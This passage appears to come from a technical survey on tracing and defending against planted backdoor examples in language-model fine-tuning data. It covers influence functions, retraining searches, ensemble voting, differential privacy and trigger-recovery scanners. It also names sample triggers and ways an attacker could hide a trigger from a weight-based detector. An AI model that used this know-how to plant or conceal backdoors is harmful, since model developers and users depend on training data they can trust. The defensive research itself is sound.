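No attacker had written these examples or given them a trigger, so by the usual definition each would be a false alarm in a search for planted data. They still did damage when Guan and colleagues collected them. A company that removes its highest-scoring pairs may therefore get a safer model even if none were planted. But it would also lose rare and useful examples, and it still wouldn't know whether an attacker had contributed to the data.

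## Tracing a bad output back to the training example

Many clean pairs change a model's weights as much as a planted pair does, so a defender can't identify the malicious pair from the size or shape of its update. A bad output narrows the search because the defender knows what to look for. Suppose a customer complains that the model sneered at a politician in an answer about train times. The company has the prompt, the answer and its 10,000 training pairs, and it can look for the pair that made this answer more probable. Researchers call this training data attribution.

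A text search is unlikely to help, because a sneer has no fixed wording and the planted pair may share no unusual words with the answer the customer saw.

Having only one planted pair could help here. As with self-influence, a lone pair has no similar pairs to share the responsibility with.

### The influence formula

The most direct test would be to retrain the model without each pair in turn, which would take 10,000 training runs. Influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s, estimate the result from a single trained model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the derivation in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*

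Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples, written R(θ). Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε · L(z, θ) instead. The gradient is zero at the new minimum:

∇R(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

If ε is small, the new weights lie close to the old ones. The gradient of R was zero at θ*, and moving the weights by Δθ changes it by about HΔθ. Here H is the Hessian, a square table that records how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. So HΔθ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, which gives

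Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing the example altogether corresponds to ε = −1/N. The loss on the bad output, q, then rises by about

(1/N) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The part after 1/N is the influence score. A positive score means the example made the bad output more likely, although some papers use the opposite sign.

Without H⁻¹, this is the dot product of two gradients. The Hessian corrects for the rest of the data. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of the bad output is (1, 1). A clean pair has the gradient (10, 0) and the planted pair has (0, 1). The dot products are 10 and 1, so the clean pair ranks first. But if the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second, the scores become 0.1 and 1, and the planted pair ranks first. Many clean examples hold the first weight in place, so adding or removing one hardly moves it. In principle, the correction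 favours a planted pair that pushes in a direction the clean data don't use, like the attack in Peinemann and colleagues' proof.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it. Fine-tuning a language model for a few epochs doesn't guarantee either condition. Researchers usually add a small number, λ, to the diagonal of H to make it invertible. Li and colleagues argue that in a large model this makes the inverse almost the same in every direction, which reduces the formula to the plain product of gradients. Their argument only works if λ is large compared with the curvature, so it may not apply everywhere. In their experiments, though, methods with and without the Hessian often gave similar results.

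### What EK-FAC and TRAK approximate

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights would have 64 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. The two best-known methods for avoiding the full computation are EK-FAC and TRAK.

EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It ignores how weights in different layers interact. Within each layer, it approximates the Hessian using two smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects this estimate by measuring the curvature again along the matrices' eigenvectors. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact Hessian would have 281 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 34 million in total.

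TRAK compresses the gradients instead. A random projection turns the gradient of each training document into a few thousand numbers, φ. Apart from a little damping, the score of document d for output q is

(1 − p̄) · φ_qᵀ (Σ φφᵀ)⁻¹ φ_d

The sum runs over all the documents and replaces the Hessian. Here p̄ is the average probability the model assigns to the words of document d, so the first factor is small when the model has memorised d.

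The formula gives a reason to expect TRAK to do best when there is a single cause. Suppose k documents have the same compressed gradient and no other document's gradient has a component in that direction. The sum is then k times as large in that direction as it would be with one document, so each of the k gets only 1/k of the score a lone document would get.

### One document or fifty

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, introduced in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, which it could only have learned from the fine-tuning documents. In the main task, each fact paired a made-up function with the one made-up value it always returns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, which were 109 to 170 words long and ranged from tutorials to cheat sheets.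 Yu and colleagues then asked the model for a function's output, using wording and numbers that appeared in none of the documents, and had each attribution method rank the documents by their influence on the answer.

There were 50 facts, and the number of documents about each varied from 1 to 50. Recall is the share of a fact's N documents that the method placed in its top N. With one document per fact, it is how often the right document came first. The results are averages over three training runs, except for BM25, a search-engine formula that counts shared words and doesn't use the model.

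| Documents per fact | Documents in total | TRAK | EK-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 88% | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | 250 | 53% | 74% | 100% |
| 10 | 500 | 24% | 67% | 100% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 8% | 37% | 100% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 7% | 45% | 100% |

TRAK's results matched the prediction closely, while EK-FAC's declined more slowly and less evenly. Most of the other gradient methods did badly throughout. When there was only one right document, the plain product of gradients ranked it first for 1% of questions, slightly worse than guessing. With 50, its recall rose to 11%. Having a single cause therefore made tracing easier only for methods that already worked fairly well.

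Yu and colleagues also added distractors, one for each document. Each distractor copied the exact wording of the test question and ended in the correct value, but was about a different function. TRAK's recall fell to 1% or less regardless of the number of documents per fact. EK-FAC's recall fell to 7% with one document per fact and to 18% with 50. BM25's recall was still between 89% and 100%.

TRAK failed largely because of the factor 1 − p̄. The model had memorised the real documents, so their factor was below 0.01, while the poorly learned distractors had a factor of nearly 0.2. When Yu and colleagues dropped the factor, TRAK's recall with one document per fact rose from 1% to 85%, even with the distractors present. The same factor would lower the score of a lone planted pair that the model has trained on many times.

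### Tokens that the model already predicts

The same penalty is built into the ordinary training loss. For a token that the model predicts with probability p, the loss is −log p, and its gradient satisfies

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

A token with a probability of 0.5 keeps half of the gradient on the right, and one with a probability of 0.99 keeps only a hundredth. After several epochs, the model may predict the planted sentence almost perfectly, so its tokens, which matter most to the defender, contribute least to the scores. Yu and colleagues remove the factor by computing the scores from the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). This changes only the scoring, so the defender can train the model as usual.

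Averaging also adds noise. The documents were about 240 to 270 tokens long on average, and only a few of those tokens gave the function's value. Yu and colleagues therefore scored every token separately and kept only the ten highest scores in each document.

With 50 documents per fact and distractors, the plain product of gradients had a recall of 1%. Keeping the top ten tokens raised recall to 30%, switching to log-odds instead raised it to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%. Across six methods and all the tasks, the combination improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points on average.

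The results with one document per fact are the most relevant to a single planted example. With both changes, EK-FAC and the plain product of gradients ranked the right document first every time without distractors and 98% of the time with them. TRAK's standard version can't use the second change because it compresses the gradient of the whole document at once. Its recall with 50 documents stayed at 7%.

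A defender has to guess how many tokens to keep, having no known answers to tune the number on. Ten would be enough for "Mind the third stair.", which has about seven, but a sneer spread over a paragraph might need more. Averaging over all the tokens is also risky in a dataset with both long and short answers. The distractors were only about 12 tokens long, and dividing by length pushed them up the ranking. With log-odds and distractors, EK-FAC's average recall was 18% when Yu and colleagues averaged the token scores and 99% when they added them.

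### From invented facts to backdoors

A made-up function name is a little like a trigger, because a rare token in the prompt produces a fixed output. But the benchmark is easier than a real investigation. The answer is a single token, and the question always contains a name that otherwise occurs only in the documents about that function, which is why BM25 did so well. A defender who had such a name to search for wouldn't need influence scores.

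The benchmark's other task uses ordinary words. The model learned invented rules for sorting objects, such as sending a suitcase to one queue if it has a red strap and to another if it doesn't. EK-FAC's average recall on this task was only 19%, which rose to 55% with both changes. With three documents per rule, the fewest in the main tests, its recall rose from 26% to 80%. Yu and colleagues left out the case of one document per rule because the models hadn't learned the rules. The models chose the right queue 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

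By contrast, one document was usually enough to teach a function, and those models gave the right value for 89% of new questions. They had trained on each document 200 times, and each document presented the fact in at least two forms with four worked inputs. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can generalise from a single training document, although the training was extreme and made the models much worse at predicting ordinary English.

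The fall in recall as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50 may have other causes, because the dataset also grew from 50 documents to 2,500 and the number of training passes fell from 200 to 4. Yu and colleagues' results for different numbers of facts help separate these possible causes. The two settings in the table both have 250 documents and 40 passes, but one has twice as many documents per fact.

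| Setting | TRAK | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 facts, 5 documents each | 53% | 74% |
| 25 facts, 10 documents each | 32% | 62% |

Repetition therefore hurts both methods even when the dataset stays the same size. For TRAK, it seems to account for most of the drop from 53% to 24% between 5 and 10 documents per fact. This is only one comparison, and it is weak evidence about the fall between 10 and 50. Compression also affects TRAK's recall, which fell only from 97% to 51% over the whole range when TRAK kept about 127,000 numbers for each gradient instead of 4,000.

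A larger dataset can also make the responsible document harder to find. With ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall was 62% for 25 facts, 67% for 50 and only 22% for 100. With one document per fact, TRAK did better as the number of facts rose, scoring 74%, 88% and 90%. But 100 facts with one document each make a dataset of only 100 documents, a hundredth of the size of the copper teapot dataset. Suppose a method ranks the responsible document above any given clean one 99.9% of the time. The responsible document would almost always come first among 50 documents, but among 10,000, about ten clean documents would rank above it.

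The examples that state a fact can also differ from those the model relies on. Yu and colleagues tested this on an older dataset of 1.56 million examples by removing the top-ranked examples for 50 facts and retraining. When they removed 11,522 examples, the log-odds change increased the drop in accuracy on those facts from 8 to 40 percentage points for TRAK and from 30 to 44 for EK-FAC. Removing every example labelled as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so the model could evidently draw on other examples. A lone planted pair should have fewer substitutes, so the example that demonstrates the behaviour is more likely to be the one that caused it.

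The calculation is practical for a serious incident. On an A100, Yu and colleagues' EK-FAC runs took about 7.7 hours per 1,000 documents, so 10,000 pairs should take about 77 hours. The measured time also covered two simpler methods, both kinds of loss and 200 questions, so tracing one complaint should take less. TRAK would take between five and six hours.

### Tests with planted examples

Tests on actual backdoors have planted groups of examples, and most of their results are less encouraging. At a 2024 workshop, Li, Li and colleagues presented *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, which starts from a single bad output, as a company with one complaint would. They planted sets of images in the training data of image models, and EK-FAC could not reliably trace the bad output to the planted images. They instead alter the input that produced the bad output and recalculate the scores.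 The alterations consistently break the link between the planted images and the bad output, so the planted images' scores drop sharply, while clean images' scores don't change in any consistent way.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* includes a backdoor test with about 300 planted examples for each trigger, a phrase such as "sudo mode" at the end of a harmful request. Li and colleagues checked whether the highest-ranked training example had the same trigger as the bad output. Three influence methods were right 72% to 82% of the time with one trigger, but only 16% to 43% of the time with five. The data also included refusals without a trigger. If these refusals formed one more group of the same size, guessing would be right 50% of the time with one trigger and 17% with five.

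In another test, they kept the number of harmful examples at 20 and added more harmless ones. With 20 harmless examples, the influence methods identified a harmful example as the most influential more than 80% of the time. With about 230, none did so more than 21% of the time. The added harmless examples alone caused this drop. A single planted pair among 9,999 clean ones is far more diluted.

A much simpler method did better in both tests. It compares the model's internal state at the end of the bad output with its state at the end of each training example, and it picked a correct example 96% to 100% of the time. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, develops this idea further. Its method, representation gradient tracing, describes each example by two lists of numbers. One is the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, and the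 other shows how that state would have to change to make the first token of the response more probable. The method joins the two lists and ranks training examples by how closely their joined lists match that of the bad output.

The backdoor test had 250 planted examples in 5,000, each with "TY" at the start of the prompt and a response with altered sentiment. On three models, the ten examples the new method ranked highest were all planted. For the methods based on weight gradients, the best figure was 24%, and most were close to the 5% expected from random choice. On a similar task, the new method took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for a standard influence function.

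A single planted pair would probably be harder to find. With 250 planted examples, the top ten only have to include the ten that most resemble the bad output, whereas a single pair has to outrank every clean example by itself. The complaint about train times might match a clean question about train times much better than a planted question about shade. The benchmark's distractors caused this kind of failure. When Yu and colleagues ranked documents by the model's final internal state, the right document came first 9% of the time when there was one document per fact, and never when there were distractors. Using the first token of the response is another weakness, because the copper teapot response shows the target behaviour only at the end.

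### Starting from many bad outputs

A company that can reproduce the behaviour has more evidence than a single complaint provides. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) started with 150 prompts that made OLMo 2, an open language model, comply with harmful requests. The prompts added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, to requests the model would usually have refused otherwise.

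They compared the model's internal state for the compliant response with its state for the earlier refusal, and averaged the difference over the 150 prompts. This average, the probe, points from refusing towards complying. OLMo 2's training data consisted of 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so they could compute the same kind of difference for each pair and rank the pairs by how closely that difference aligned with the probe. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead cut it by 78%.

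Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge. At the same rates, ranking 10,000 pairs would cost less than $1, about $8 and about $13, respectively. The defender also has to train a model or find an earlier version for comparison. Instruction data contain no rejected responses, but the base model's answers could perhaps take their place.

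The harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 came from a large number of badly labelled pairs, none of them planted, and the intervention changed 8% of the dataset. Averaging over 150 prompts should also help to isolate what a lone planted pair taught the model, since it removes whatever is specific to topics such as gardening or train times. But Xiao and Aranguri didn't need to single out one pair, and their results don't show how high a lone pair would rank.

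*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared influence methods with a content judge. The dataset had 13,698 examples, of which 6,849 gave bad medical advice, and none contained a trigger. Training on the bad advice made the model misbehave on unrelated questions. Epifano collected 71 of these bad outputs and scored every training example for its influence on them. To check the scores, Epifano deleted groups of 685 examples, retrained the model each time, and measured how much less probable the bad outputs became.

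A correlation of 1 would mean the scores ranked the groups perfectly. On the ten groups that Epifano used to choose and tune the methods, the best influence method reached 0.87 and EK-FAC reached 0.78. On 20 new groups, the correlations fell to −0.05 and 0.09, no better than random scores. Six of the first ten groups came from an earlier gradient ranking, which probably made them unusually easy for gradient methods.

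The test on new groups was weak, though. Even a detector that correctly identified every planted example would have scored only 0.04. Each group was a random sample from a dataset that was half planted, so nearly all of them contained between about 315 and 370 planted examples, and deleting any one group had much the same effect. The failure shows that the high early scores were misleading, but it doesn't show that influence methods can't find planted examples.

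The content judge's top 685 examples included 684 planted ones, and the influence method's included 526, compared with about 343 for a random choice. The judge also cost only a few dollars, while scoring the data with all the influence methods took almost 12 hours on an H100, a faster chip than the A100. However, bad medical advice is visible in the text, and a judge has much less evidence to use with the long weekend pair.

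Influence scores can also poorly predict what happens when a defender acts on them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC to choose 2.5% of the data based on its estimated effect on how readily a model declines to answer impossible questions. None of the data was planted. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight didn't reliably move the behaviour in the predicted direction. The influence formula describes a tiny change in the weight of one example, so deleting one pair in 10,000 is closer to what it was designed for. But if that pair alone causes the backdoor, removing it could change the model much more than the formula assumes.

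### If nobody has seen a bad output

The main objection to attribution is that there may never be a reported bad output to trace. An attacker who uses the trigger has no reason to report the result, and a customer who uses it by accident may not notice anything unusual about a compost recommendation.

Li (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*. The attack planted 1,000 examples in a pool of 50,000, replacing people's names with "James Bond" and labelling the text as positive. Li computed each training example's average influence on a set of test texts, then reversed the sentiment of those texts and computed it again. A normal example's influence should change sign. A planted example has taught the model to respond to the name, so its influence should stay strong and keep the same sign.

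In a test on 1,000 examples, 33 of them planted, a single reversal caught all 33, but its precision was 3.5%, so it must have flagged more than 900 examples. Li then used six transformations, including adding "not" and swapping words for their opposites, and flagged only examples that looked suspicious under several kinds of transformation. This caught about 30 of the 33 with no false alarms.

The method scores each example separately, which is promising for finding a single planted one. However, it depends on a task with a natural opposite, and it isn't clear what the opposite of a question about a shady flower bed would be. The test texts also have to reveal the planted example's influence. If none of them contains the trigger, a backdoor that activates only on the trigger may have little effect on them.

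*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a method that searches a collection of outputs for any that depend unusually heavily on a few training examples. A company could apply the method to its logs without knowing which answers are bad.

They first had to deal with the penalty on well-learned examples. Ordinary influence scores favour training examples with large gradients, which are mostly the ones that the model predicts badly. Renormalised influence divides each gradient by its own length, so that only its direction counts. The score adds up the results from several points during training:

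score(z, q) = Σ ηₜ · cos(∇L(z, θₜ), ∇L(q, θₜ))

where θₜ are the weights at point t, ηₜ is the learning rate at that point, and the cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This has much the same purpose as Yu and colleagues' log-odds, but it rescales the gradient of a whole example rather than that of each token.

For each output, the defender then has one score per training example. To see how exceptional the highest scores are, the defender subtracts the median and divides by a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort. An ordinary answer about train times is influenced slightly by many examples, while an answer altered by a backdoor should have a few scores far above the rest, which identify the planted examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on image, speech and text models against attacks that used groups of planted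 examples, and in some cases found every planted example without flagging a clean one.

For a group of planted pairs, the method judges each output by, for example, its tenth-highest score, so a single extreme score isn't enough to flag it. A lone planted pair produces only one exceptional score, so the defender has to use the highest score, which is much more likely to be large by chance. If the scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 10,000 would typically be almost four standard deviations above the average even with no planted pair.

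Rare clean examples would cause false alarms here too, because the answer to a customer's question about bees may depend on the dataset's only beekeeping pair as heavily as a triggered answer depends on the planted pair. The defender would have to read both the output and the training pair to tell a false alarm from a backdoor. This is still easier than judging the pair alone, because an answer about train times that depends on a gardening pair is suspicious.

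The company also has to examine an output from a prompt that contains the trigger. Before release, the only prompt certain to contain it is the planted one. A defender could run all 10,000 training prompts through the model, but the most influential example for each answer would often be the training pair that the prompt came from, so the defender would be measuring self-influence again.

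## Using trained models to narrow the search

A defender can also test whole models instead of scoring pairs. They can train models on different parts of the data and see which ones misbehave, but this requires a prompt that brings out the bad behaviour, such as one from a customer's complaint. Before anyone complains, they can try to recover the trigger from the finished model and search the data for it.

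### Leaving pairs out

Leave-one-out training measures a pair's effect directly by retraining the model without that pair. At the speed *AutoBackdoor* reports, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 pairs takes about 50 minutes on one A100, so retraining once for every pair would take almost a year.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang get nearly the same information from far fewer models. Like Meeus and colleagues, who trained 1,000 models on random halves of their data, they train each model on a random subset. The memorisation score of a labelled example i is

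mem(i) = P(correct on i | trained with i) − P(correct on i | trained without i)

where each probability is the share of those models that label i correctly. The same comparison on a different input gives the influence of i on that input. Feldman and Zhang describe their estimates as essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out training.

Feldman and Zhang found that neural networks memorise outliers and mislabelled images, but also genuine images that help them recognise similar ones. A training example's influence on a known bad output is therefore a better sign that it was planted than how strongly models memorise it. If the prompt contains the trigger, only models trained on the planted pair should misbehave, so the defender can find that pair with far fewer than 1,000 models.

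### A halving search

Suppose the company with the copper teapot dataset has a prompt that sets off the backdoor. A text search would find the sentence about the stair immediately, but a behaviour with no fixed wording calls for something like this:

1. Treat all 10,000 pairs as suspects and split them into two halves.
2. Train a model without the first half of the suspects, but keep every pair that is no longer a suspect.
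3. Give the model several prompts that contain the trigger. If it misbehaves, the planted pair is in the second half. If it doesn't, the pair is in the first half.
4. Split the guilty half and repeat.

The number of suspects falls from 10,000 to 5,000, then 2,500, and reaches one after 14 rounds, because 2¹⁴ (16,384) is more than 10,000. The 14 models train on about 130,000 pairs in total, which would take about 11 hours on one A100. Training only on the remaining suspects would take much less compute, but a backdoor may depend on the clean data around it, so the defender should remove as little as possible.

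A halving search works best when there is only one planted pair. If there were 50, each half would contain about 25, and training on either half might produce the backdoor. The defender then couldn't rule out either half after the first round.

### When training runs disagree

The search above assumes that the planted pair creates the backdoor every time, but differences in shuffling could make it fail in some runs. Suppose it succeeds in 80% of runs, and no model misbehaves without it. When the pair is in the training data, there is a 20% chance that the model behaves normally and the defender clears the half that contains it. The pair is in the training data in about half of the rounds, so each round has about a 10% chance of error. The chance of getting all 14 rounds right is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%.

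The defender can avoid these errors by narrowing the list of suspects only when a model misbehaves. In each round, they train one model without the first half of the suspects and another without the second half, and repeat both until one misbehaves. That model's training data must have included the planted pair. If the pair plants the backdoor in a fraction p of the runs that include it, the whole search takes 28/p runs on average.

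| Runs in which the pair creates the backdoor | Chance of success with one run per round | Average runs when waiting for misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 31 |
| 80% | 23% | 35 |
| 50% | 2% | 56 |
| 10% | 0.02% | 280 |

At about 46 minutes per run, 56 runs would take 43 hours on one A100 and 280 would take nine days. This is practical when investigating a serious incident, even when the backdoor is unreliable.

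Vague target behaviours, such as sneering at a politician, are harder to detect this way. A clean model might occasionally produce a sneering reply too, so one such reply doesn't prove that the planted pair was in the training data. The defender would have to train several models on each half of the data, test them on many prompts, and compare how often the two groups produce sneering replies.

The company could also train all the models at once, each on a random half of the data. If a model misbehaves, the company can rule out the pairs it didn't train on. After 20 misbehaving models, the expected number of clean pairs not yet ruled out is 9,999/2²⁰, or about 0.01. If the planted pair works half the time when a model trains on it, about 80 models would be enough. Training them would take 33 hours of computing in total, but a company with many chips could finish in under an hour. The drawback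 is that each model trains on only half of the clean data.

### Recovering influences from many subsets

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, extend this reasoning to outputs that depend on several training examples. Suppose there are n examples and K subsets. Let y list the effect of each subset on one output, and let w list the unknown influence of each example. M is a table with a 1 wherever a subset contains an example and a 0 elsewhere. If influences simply add up, then

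y ≈ Mw

There are far fewer subsets than examples, so many different values of w fit equally well. STRIDE assumes that only a few examples matter, and looks for the w that minimises

½‖y − Mw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

The first term measures how badly w fits the results. The second is a constant, λ, times the sum of the absolute influences, and it pushes most of the influences to zero. Dagli and colleagues prove that if k of the n examples matter, a number of subsets proportional to k · ln(n/k) is enough to identify them exactly. The proof requires that the effects add exactly and that no small group of examples shares too many subsets. For one example among 10,000, k · ln(n/k) is only about 9.

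STRIDE also avoids retraining. For each subset, it trains a small add-on that adjusts the activations of a single fixed model. The add-on is trained to make the texts in its subset more probable while leaving predictions on other texts almost unchanged. STRIDE then uses the add-on's effect on an output to estimate the effect of training on that subset.

The results on fine-tuned models are modest. Dagli and colleagues compared the predicted effects of training subsets with the effects of retraining, using a score where 1 is a perfect ranking. On four instruction datasets, STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.40. It ranked first of ten methods on two datasets, second on one and third on the other.

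The assumption that few examples matter also looks doubtful for fine-tuning. On the Alpaca dataset, STRIDE assigned nonzero influence to 16,732 of the 51,760 instruction pairs for a typical output. By the formula, identifying that many would take on the order of 19,000 subsets, but the test used 100. A backdoor that depends on one pair would fit the assumption much better.

The closest test to a search for planted data used leaked exam questions. Dagli and colleagues put 100 copies of each of 22 to 68 maths problems into about 22,600 training examples. They asked the model each problem and checked whether its copies were among the training examples with the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores. STRIDE found 32.6% of the copies, LoGRA, a gradient method, found 62.1%, and the two together found 74.2%.

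A single copy would probably be harder to find, because the add-ons are deliberately too small to memorise individual examples. Their size helps them capture general effects but could erase the contribution of one planted pair. Actually retraining the model looks more dependable for a company that can reproduce the bad behaviour.

### Letting many models vote

Some training methods limit what any one example can do, so the defender doesn't have to find it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts using a hash, a fixed calculation on each example's content. They train one classifier on each part, and the classifiers vote on every input.

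An added example reaches only one classifier, so it can change only one vote. If the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result can't change with fewer than r + 1 added examples, where

r = ⌊(a − b − t)/2⌋

and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. A vote of 60 to 40 withstands at least nine planted examples, and a lead of three is always enough to withstand one. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may go to a different classifier, so it takes a lead of five to be safe. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does nothing to a model trained on clean data.

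Levine and Feizi could guarantee the prediction for at least half of their test images against more than 500 added training images on a dataset of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. A later version, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several classifiers. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) holds and each classifier learns as much as possible from its data, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may not be much more to gain.

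That condition is hard to meet because, with 100 parts, each model in the copper teapot example would learn from only 100 pairs. Training all 100 models would take about as much computing as training a single model, since each pair goes to only one of them, but answering a question would take 100 times as much.

Voting is also harder for generated text, because 100 language models would rarely write the same answer. They could vote on each token instead. "Mind the third stair." would then almost certainly lose, since 99 models would vote to end the response. But many words in an ordinary answer have close alternatives, and a single vote could decide between "ferns" and "hostas". The models would then continue from different text, so the guarantee covers a whole answer only if every token wins by a safe margin.

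If the defender has a prompt that sets off the backdoor, and only one of the 100 separate models misbehaves on it, the planted pair is probably among the 100 pairs used to train that model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to protect people whose data go into a calculation. A training method satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set of outcomes S,

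P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(model from D′ is in S) + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. Small values of ε and δ mean that adding or removing one example barely changes what the model is likely to learn.

Suppose D is a dataset that contains the planted pair, and D′ is the same dataset without it. Suppose also that differentially private training with ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001 produces the backdoor in one of every million runs on D′. Since e³ is about 20, training on D can produce it in at most about 3 runs in 100,000. With ε = 8, the limit rises to 0.3%. For k planted examples, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), so at ε = 3 the guarantee gives no useful limit for 50 examples.

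The usual method is DP-SGD, which changes each training step in two ways. It shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a limit C, then adds random noise to the total:

update direction = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

where B is the batch size and gᵢ is the gradient of example i. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains why this suits the problem: planted examples tend to have longer gradients that point in unusual directions. Clipping limits their length, and noise obscures their direction. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), Ma, Zhu and Hsu found that the attacks they designed did less damage than the theory allows, so the real protection may be better than the formula suggests.

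Unlike voting, differential privacy extends easily to generated text, because the guarantee covers the trained model and therefore anything it writes. The guarantee also limits the average attack success rate in the same way as it limits the probability of a backdoor. But it offers little protection against behaviour that clean models already show. If a clean model recommends a real compost brand in 10% of gardening answers, multiplying that rate by 20 gives a limit above 100%.

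The main drawback is that the method can't distinguish a planted pair from the dataset's only pair about beekeeping, so the model learns little from either. Feldman and Zhang found that memorising rare examples improves accuracy on rare kinds of input, and companies often fine-tune models to get that accuracy.

This limitation could help a detector that looks for high loss. The loss on the planted pair normally falls as the model memorises it, but a privately trained model shouldn't memorise the pair, so the loss should stay high. The loss on the beekeeping pair would stay high too. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (2019) combines private training with a search for high-loss examples.

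### Testing candidate triggers

If nobody has seen the backdoor at work, the defender can try to recover the trigger from the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test this in *ToxScreen*. They started with six language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and taught them to answer harmful requests, label dangerous text as safe, write negatively, or disparage a particular person. The triggers included the word "pls", a sentence giving the year, various names for Joe Biden, and a youthful style of slang.

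Most of the models were trained on data in which 10% of the examples were planted. Judging by the reported dataset sizes, that is roughly 100 planted examples per model.

Hughes and colleagues consider a defender who has the model and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data. They argue that searching for any unusual trigger would produce too many false alarms, because even "Respond Spanish:" changes how a normal model behaves. They assume the defender lacks the data partly because they think checking data for backdoors is easy, which is reasonable for 100 planted examples but not for one.

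The simplest method was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues added the true trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A real defender could not be sure that the trigger was on the list, especially if it was a phrase such as "copper teapot morning".

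Many of the failures happened because other tokens also worked. In one Llama model, a typical random token made the model answer 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model, the true trigger ranked 345th at best. Methods that optimise a prompt to produce the bad behaviour never found the trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that weaken a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

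Hughes and colleagues had some success separating triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the input affects the weights involved in refusing, then calculating how much a candidate reduces that effect. Planted triggers usually reduced it more than jailbreaks did. In an earlier set of tests, this method recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Another kind of scanner checks whether the model's output reproduces the planted data. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, tested one that samples text from the model under 510 different settings and looks for recurring strings. It flagged two of four models with explicit triggers, and in those two the trigger appeared in more than half of the samples. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the same idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter,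 and only 1 of 512 samples was related to it. This approach is unlikely to find a single planted pair, since models often fail to reproduce text that occurs once in the data.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from the suspect's, which leaves a table of changes, ΔW, for each part of the network. For every token k, it then calculates how strongly these changes act on x(k), the internal numbers that represent that token in the base model:

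s(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens regardless of the data, so raw scores are almost useless. Khilar measures how many standard deviations each token's score lies above that token's average in a few clean fine-tuned models. The token with the highest result is the candidate trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

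It named part of the true trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. Each model had at most half a billion parameters and trained on roughly 250 planted examples. A single planted pair would change the weights much less, possibly about as much as a rare word in a clean pair.

Khilar also found attacks that defeat the method. An attacker can add a penalty during training that hides the trigger from the score, or leave the first layers untrained and fill them with noise. Both require control of the training process, so a contractor who can only submit a pair can't use them.

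### Backdoors without a trigger phrase

Sun and colleagues look for attacks triggered by a particular kind of task. For example, an attack might make the model mention Guatemala whenever it writes a short verse. They compare the fine-tuned model with its base model in two stages. They first measure how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ on 141 kinds of task, and keep the three with the largest differences. They then collect 90 responses per task from each model and look for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses but never in the base model's.

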